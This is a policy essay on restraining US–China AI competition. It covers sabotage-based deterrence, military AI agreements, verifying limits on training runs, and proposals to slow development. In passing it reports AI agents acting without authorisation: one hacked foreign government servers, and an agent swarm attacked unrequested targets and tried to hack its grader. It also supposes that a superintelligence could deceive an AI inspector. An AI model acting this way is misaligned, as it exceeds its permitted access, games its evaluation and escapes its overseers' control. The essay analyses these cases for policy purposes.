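Policy deserves the most blame for the American cases. Chatbots are known to invent things sometimes, and targeting staff know that records go out of date. The avoidable mistake was to rely on chatbots or records without making sure that someone had the time and the duty to check them. More accurate software would have made fewer errors, but research on automation bias suggests that it would also have given busy officers more reason to trust the errors that remained.

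Haste also mattered, but it came mostly from wars already under way. Ukraine is the only case where direct competition between two sides' technology clearly reduced human control, and those two sides were at war. The ship episode gives more modest support to the fear about peacetime rivalry, because officials used competition with China to justify spreading AI through the armed forces before they had common safeguards.

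Control can also fail without any pressure from states. During testing and internal work at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, the companies' models did things that their operators had not authorised. No army or war was involved. The technology itself was partly at fault, although competition between the companies may also have played a part.

The chatbot in the ship episode only gave a wrong answer. People then had to write a report, plan an operation and launch aircraft, and each step gave them time to find the mistake. An AI agent that could issue the orders itself would remove most of that time, and if it also worked around its limits, officials might not discover the error until the boarding had begun.

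## Deterrence, treaties and other attempts to restrain the race

Most proposals for restraining the race require rivals to trust each other at least a little, but deterrence by sabotage does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

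### Deterrence by sabotage

Suppose one state tries to build superintelligence before anyone else. If it loses control of the system, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to stop the project rather than wait to find out which. They describe a ladder of increasingly drastic steps:

1. Spies hack the phones and workplace messages of the project's staff to learn what it is doing.
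2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles hit the data centres.
5. The rival threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A government that expects this response has reason not to make the bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the superpowers are already in this position and only have to recognise it, which would spare them long treaty negotiations.

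Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear programme, is an example of secret sabotage. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. A delay of even a few months could matter a great deal in AI, but the attacker would have to keep finding new ways into its rival's systems.

The rival also has to notice the bid in time. If automated research made progress ten times faster, as Hendrycks and colleagues think it might, a government that spent three months confirming its suspicions and deciding what to do would let the project make two and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace. The switch to automated research might be invisible from outside, because the same chips in the same building could go from helping human researchers to replacing them.

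They answer that spying on AI companies is easy and will stay easy. They consider it implausible to secure American laboratories against a superpower, partly because a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them are Chinese nationals, whom the companies need. This view conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock the laboratories down. If the United States succeeded in doing so, China would no longer be able to observe the American project and would have more reason to assume the worst.

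It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten "destabilizing" projects and leave ordinary AI services alone. Fully automated AI research is the most obvious place to draw the line, but companies are approaching it gradually. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. If he is right, American companies have been getting closer to the line for months, and a Chinese official would struggle to say when sabotage became justified.

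A state could try to protect its project by building it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary data centre and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They say less about a project spread over many sites. If an attacker destroyed ten of twenty equal data centres, the project would lose half its computing power, but any surviving site could hold a full copy of the model, so the attack might not destroy what the project had learned.

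The most serious problem is that MAIM requires a state to attack first. Under mutual assured destruction, a president had to threaten retaliation only for a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM a president might have to bomb a nuclear power that had attacked nobody, because of a prediction about what its software would become. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, despite its overwhelming nuclear advantage, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Beijing might reasonably doubt that Washington would take a greater risk now.

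Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to keep sabotage from turning into war. Governments could tell each other which steps they would take and in what order, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyber weapons so they wouldn't need missiles. But the least provocative attacks are also poor deterrents. If hackers ruin a training run and leave no trace, the engineers may blame a software bug and start again. A government that knows its rival is doing this may blame sabotage for ordinary failures.

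The threat of sabotage probably makes it less attractive for a government to build a huge compound with the announced purpose of dominating everyone else. It is much less suited to stopping companies that improve their products every few weeks. It would also do little for normative control, since intelligence agencies would choose the targets in secret. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will agree to inspections to avoid being attacked, and they don't intend the standoff to last for decades.

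### Agreements on military AI

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it required little of them because neither wanted to give that decision to a machine. The statement included no provision for inspections. It also covered only the decision itself, so a president who launched missiles because an AI system had wrongly reported an attack would not have violated it.

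Broader declarations have lost support. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023, each of which ended with a text that states could endorse but that bound nobody:

| Summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

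About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul text, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the latest one. The United States started its own Political Declaration in 2023, which more than 50 countries have joined, though not China or Russia. According to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), the declaration calls for appropriate human judgement, testing, oversight and accountability. These principles are sensible, but any government can say it already follows them.

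The United Nations has hosted talks on autonomous weapons since 2014 under a convention on conventional weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one country can block a treaty that nearly all the others want. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia voting against. The secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked for a binding treaty by 2026, but the negotiators were only mandated to draft possible elements of an agreement for a review conference in November 2026. Even a successful conference could do little more than open formal negotiations, and 2026 is ending without a treaty in force.

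Fudan University reports that in March 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross was still calling for clearer rules on autonomous weapons. The committee warned that people who activate such a weapon may not know what it will hit, or exactly when and where.

Armies at war have strong reasons to resist such rules, as the jamming of drones in Ukraine shows. Compliance would also be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update could turn a thousand piloted drones into autonomous weapons overnight without changing how they look.

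### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the talks left out American export controls on chips. Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington later that week. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

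The two governments published nearly identical descriptions of the deal but disagreed on terminology. The White House said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces, calls the deal the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and never uses Trump's term.

They also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). But they did not promise to slow down or restrict any kind of AI. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Trump said he would leave regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

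The incident channel could still prevent a war. During Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. Cory Alpert argued in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that this raised the prospect of AI committing hostile acts without any political decision. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station while trying to finish an unrelated task, Chinese officials would take it for an American attack. A quick explanation through the channel might stop them from retaliating.

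For that to work, the company would have to notice the break-in and tell Washington, and Beijing would have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. The other side would also have to take the call, and China's defence minister refused one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. By 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the new channel, which incidents would count or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

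Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither government had to commit to slower development. At the summit on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules on AI and Xi asked for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

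Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. He then gave a narrower version, that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own targets during an operation that a general had approved. It would also have allowed the American plan to board the Chinese ship, since humans ordered every step after reading a chatbot's mistake.

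Trump and Xi have therefore gone further than Biden and Xi did in 2024 by covering military operations in general rather than only nuclear weapons, but their standard is loose enough that both armies already satisfy it. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Could anyone check a limit on training?

A limit on training very large models would be easier to verify than a rule about drones, because such training takes an enormous number of chips. Suppose two governments banned any training run of more than 10²⁷ calculations. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training. A company that wanted to finish in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would need

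10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 290,000 chips.

They would each use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, for a total of some 400 megawatts, as much electricity as more than 300,000 American homes use. Satellites could spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment this requires.

Inspectors would also want to know where the chips are. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to track chips, mainly to keep them from smugglers and terrorists, but an arms control agreement could use the same methods. Sellers would register every advanced chip and its owner. Each chip could also report its location by answering signals from computers at known places. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the computer. A cheat could delay the answer to make the chip seem further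 away, but could not speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

Other features could make a chip stop working unless it regularly received permission, or prevent it from joining a large cluster without approval. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest cameras that reveal tampering. Human inspectors could then make random checks. If a company had secretly removed 1 percent of its registered chips, inspectors who looked for 300 chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

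These checks don't cover unregistered chips. Companies have already sold a great many chips without tracking features, and China is developing its own. Bessent said in November that this was why Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy, though he thought China was probably many years behind. The United States can put tracking features into American chips, but it would need China's consent to put them into Chinese ones, so it is unfortunate that the September talks left chips out.

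Spreading the work across several sites is another way to cheat. Ten sites with 29,000 chips each would use about 40 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary commercial data centres. Training across distant sites is harder and slower, so the limit would still do some good.

A fixed limit would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after two years a company could get the same result with about 32,000 chips instead of 290,000. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and it would eventually affect many ordinary businesses.

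A limit on training might miss the most important activity, which is AI research done by AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Once a company had trained the first copy, it could operate the rest without another enormous training run. From outside, a data centre full of automated researchers would look much like one answering customers' questions.

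Inspectors could find out whether a chip owner had broken the rules only by examining what the chips were doing, which could expose trade secrets and military plans. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI inspector could read the code on site and report only whether the owner had complied. They call the idea speculative. Both governments would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and a superintelligence might be able to deceive it.

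Verification has the best chance of working if states reach an agreement soon, while the most advanced AI still depends on huge data centres and a few manufacturers make nearly all the chips.

### Prohibition and legislation

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser.

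The statement's demand for public support is unusual, since most proposals would allow superintelligence as soon as engineers could control it. But the statement is only a few lines long and doesn't explain who would measure scientific consensus, how anyone would enforce the ban or what should happen if a country refused.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They think armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective because each side would suspect the other of secret work. They are right about verification, but armed forces can want better hacking tools without wanting a system that nobody can switch off. A ban could allow the tools and forbid such a system, although the boundary would be hard to define. As the game models show, whether leaders would accept the ban depends largely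 on how much worse than defeat they consider a loss of control.

A single country can also restrict its own companies by law. Amodei complains that legislatures are much slower than AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the giant in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlines a law with five parts:

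- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- they would have to test the models and accept audits
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies
- speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors
- the most advanced companies would have to pace their progress.

A law like this would do more for normative control than the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September, because courts could enforce the law. But the proposal is only an outline by a company's chief executive and is far from becoming law. It would also need rules for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, or the government could do in secret what it had forbidden companies to do.

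### Amodei's plan to slow down

In 2023, Amodei opposed slowing down because he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about serious risks in the extra time. He gives two reasons for changing his mind. One is that AI has begun to speed up its own development. The other is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyber attacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

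His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has begun to give this access, and banks already work with resident government supervisors in a similar way. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. They would need help from governments, since competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

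The first step is the most useful for any later agreement. Evaluators inside a company could see whether it was using its chips to automate AI research, which satellites can't detect. However, this would reassure both governments only if Beijing trusted the evaluators in American companies and Chinese companies admitted evaluators whom Washington trusted.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But his rule against giving up the lead would allow only about three months, so nearly all the time he wants would have to come from an agreement with China. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls, and Chinese negotiators might well refuse to accept inspections and a slower pace while the United States continued to restrict China's supply of chips.

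Bauschard, citing a 2025 report by FP Analytics, objects that a large American lead might provoke China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect almost exactly this reaction from a threatened state. A lead long enough to give American companies a safe year of delay could also be long enough to provoke an attack. The danger would be smaller if outsiders could confirm that the United States was using its lead for safety, so Amodei's embedded evaluators might matter as much for avoiding war as for avoiding accidents.

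Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why Amodei should have so much influence over the pace of AI development. Anthropic was leading the commercial race when Amodei published his essay, and a slowdown agreed among companies could help it keep its lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a slowdown but also shows how few people might decide on one. Amodei's later call for legislation partly answers Karpf, since Congress would then set the rules.

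### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the most common objection to slowing down, which is that it would help China. Anthropic itself argued in May 2026 that democracies must lead in AI and that the United States should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anyone who accepts that argument has reason to be suspicious of a slowdown.

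The more China's AI progress depends on American work, the less of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down. Suppose the United States is three months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If China's speed doesn't depend on American work, China makes twelve months of progress and ends up three months ahead. If half of China's progress comes from copying American methods and learning from American models, that half also slows to half speed, so China makes nine months of progress and the two countries finish level. If China depended entirely on American work, the United States would keep its whole lead.

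*America First*, a newsletter post, makes a similar argument in reply to people who fear losing the lead, and adds that American companies could release new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal research as much. The post acknowledges that this is speculation. The idea fits the case of OpenAI's first reasoning model, whose release showed competitors that the approach worked. But slower releases combined with fast internal research would hide the most dangerous systems from the public, which is a serious drawback even if it helps preserve a lead.

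The objection also assumes that a short delay would decide the contest. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises Anthropic for treating the next two years as the only period that matters, and points out that Amodei had set out similar scenarios in January 2025. Slowing down alone is a serious gamble if AI improves quickly enough to make a few months decisive, but otherwise the United States can slow down and catch up later.

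The fear of losing the lead is a much weaker argument against restrictions that would barely slow development. The United States could bar the government from using AI to compile lists of protesters, require the Pentagon to tell Congress promptly when it waives its reviews of autonomous weapons, and make companies report an agent that breaks into a foreign computer. These measures would not delay the next model by even a day, and they require no concessions from China.
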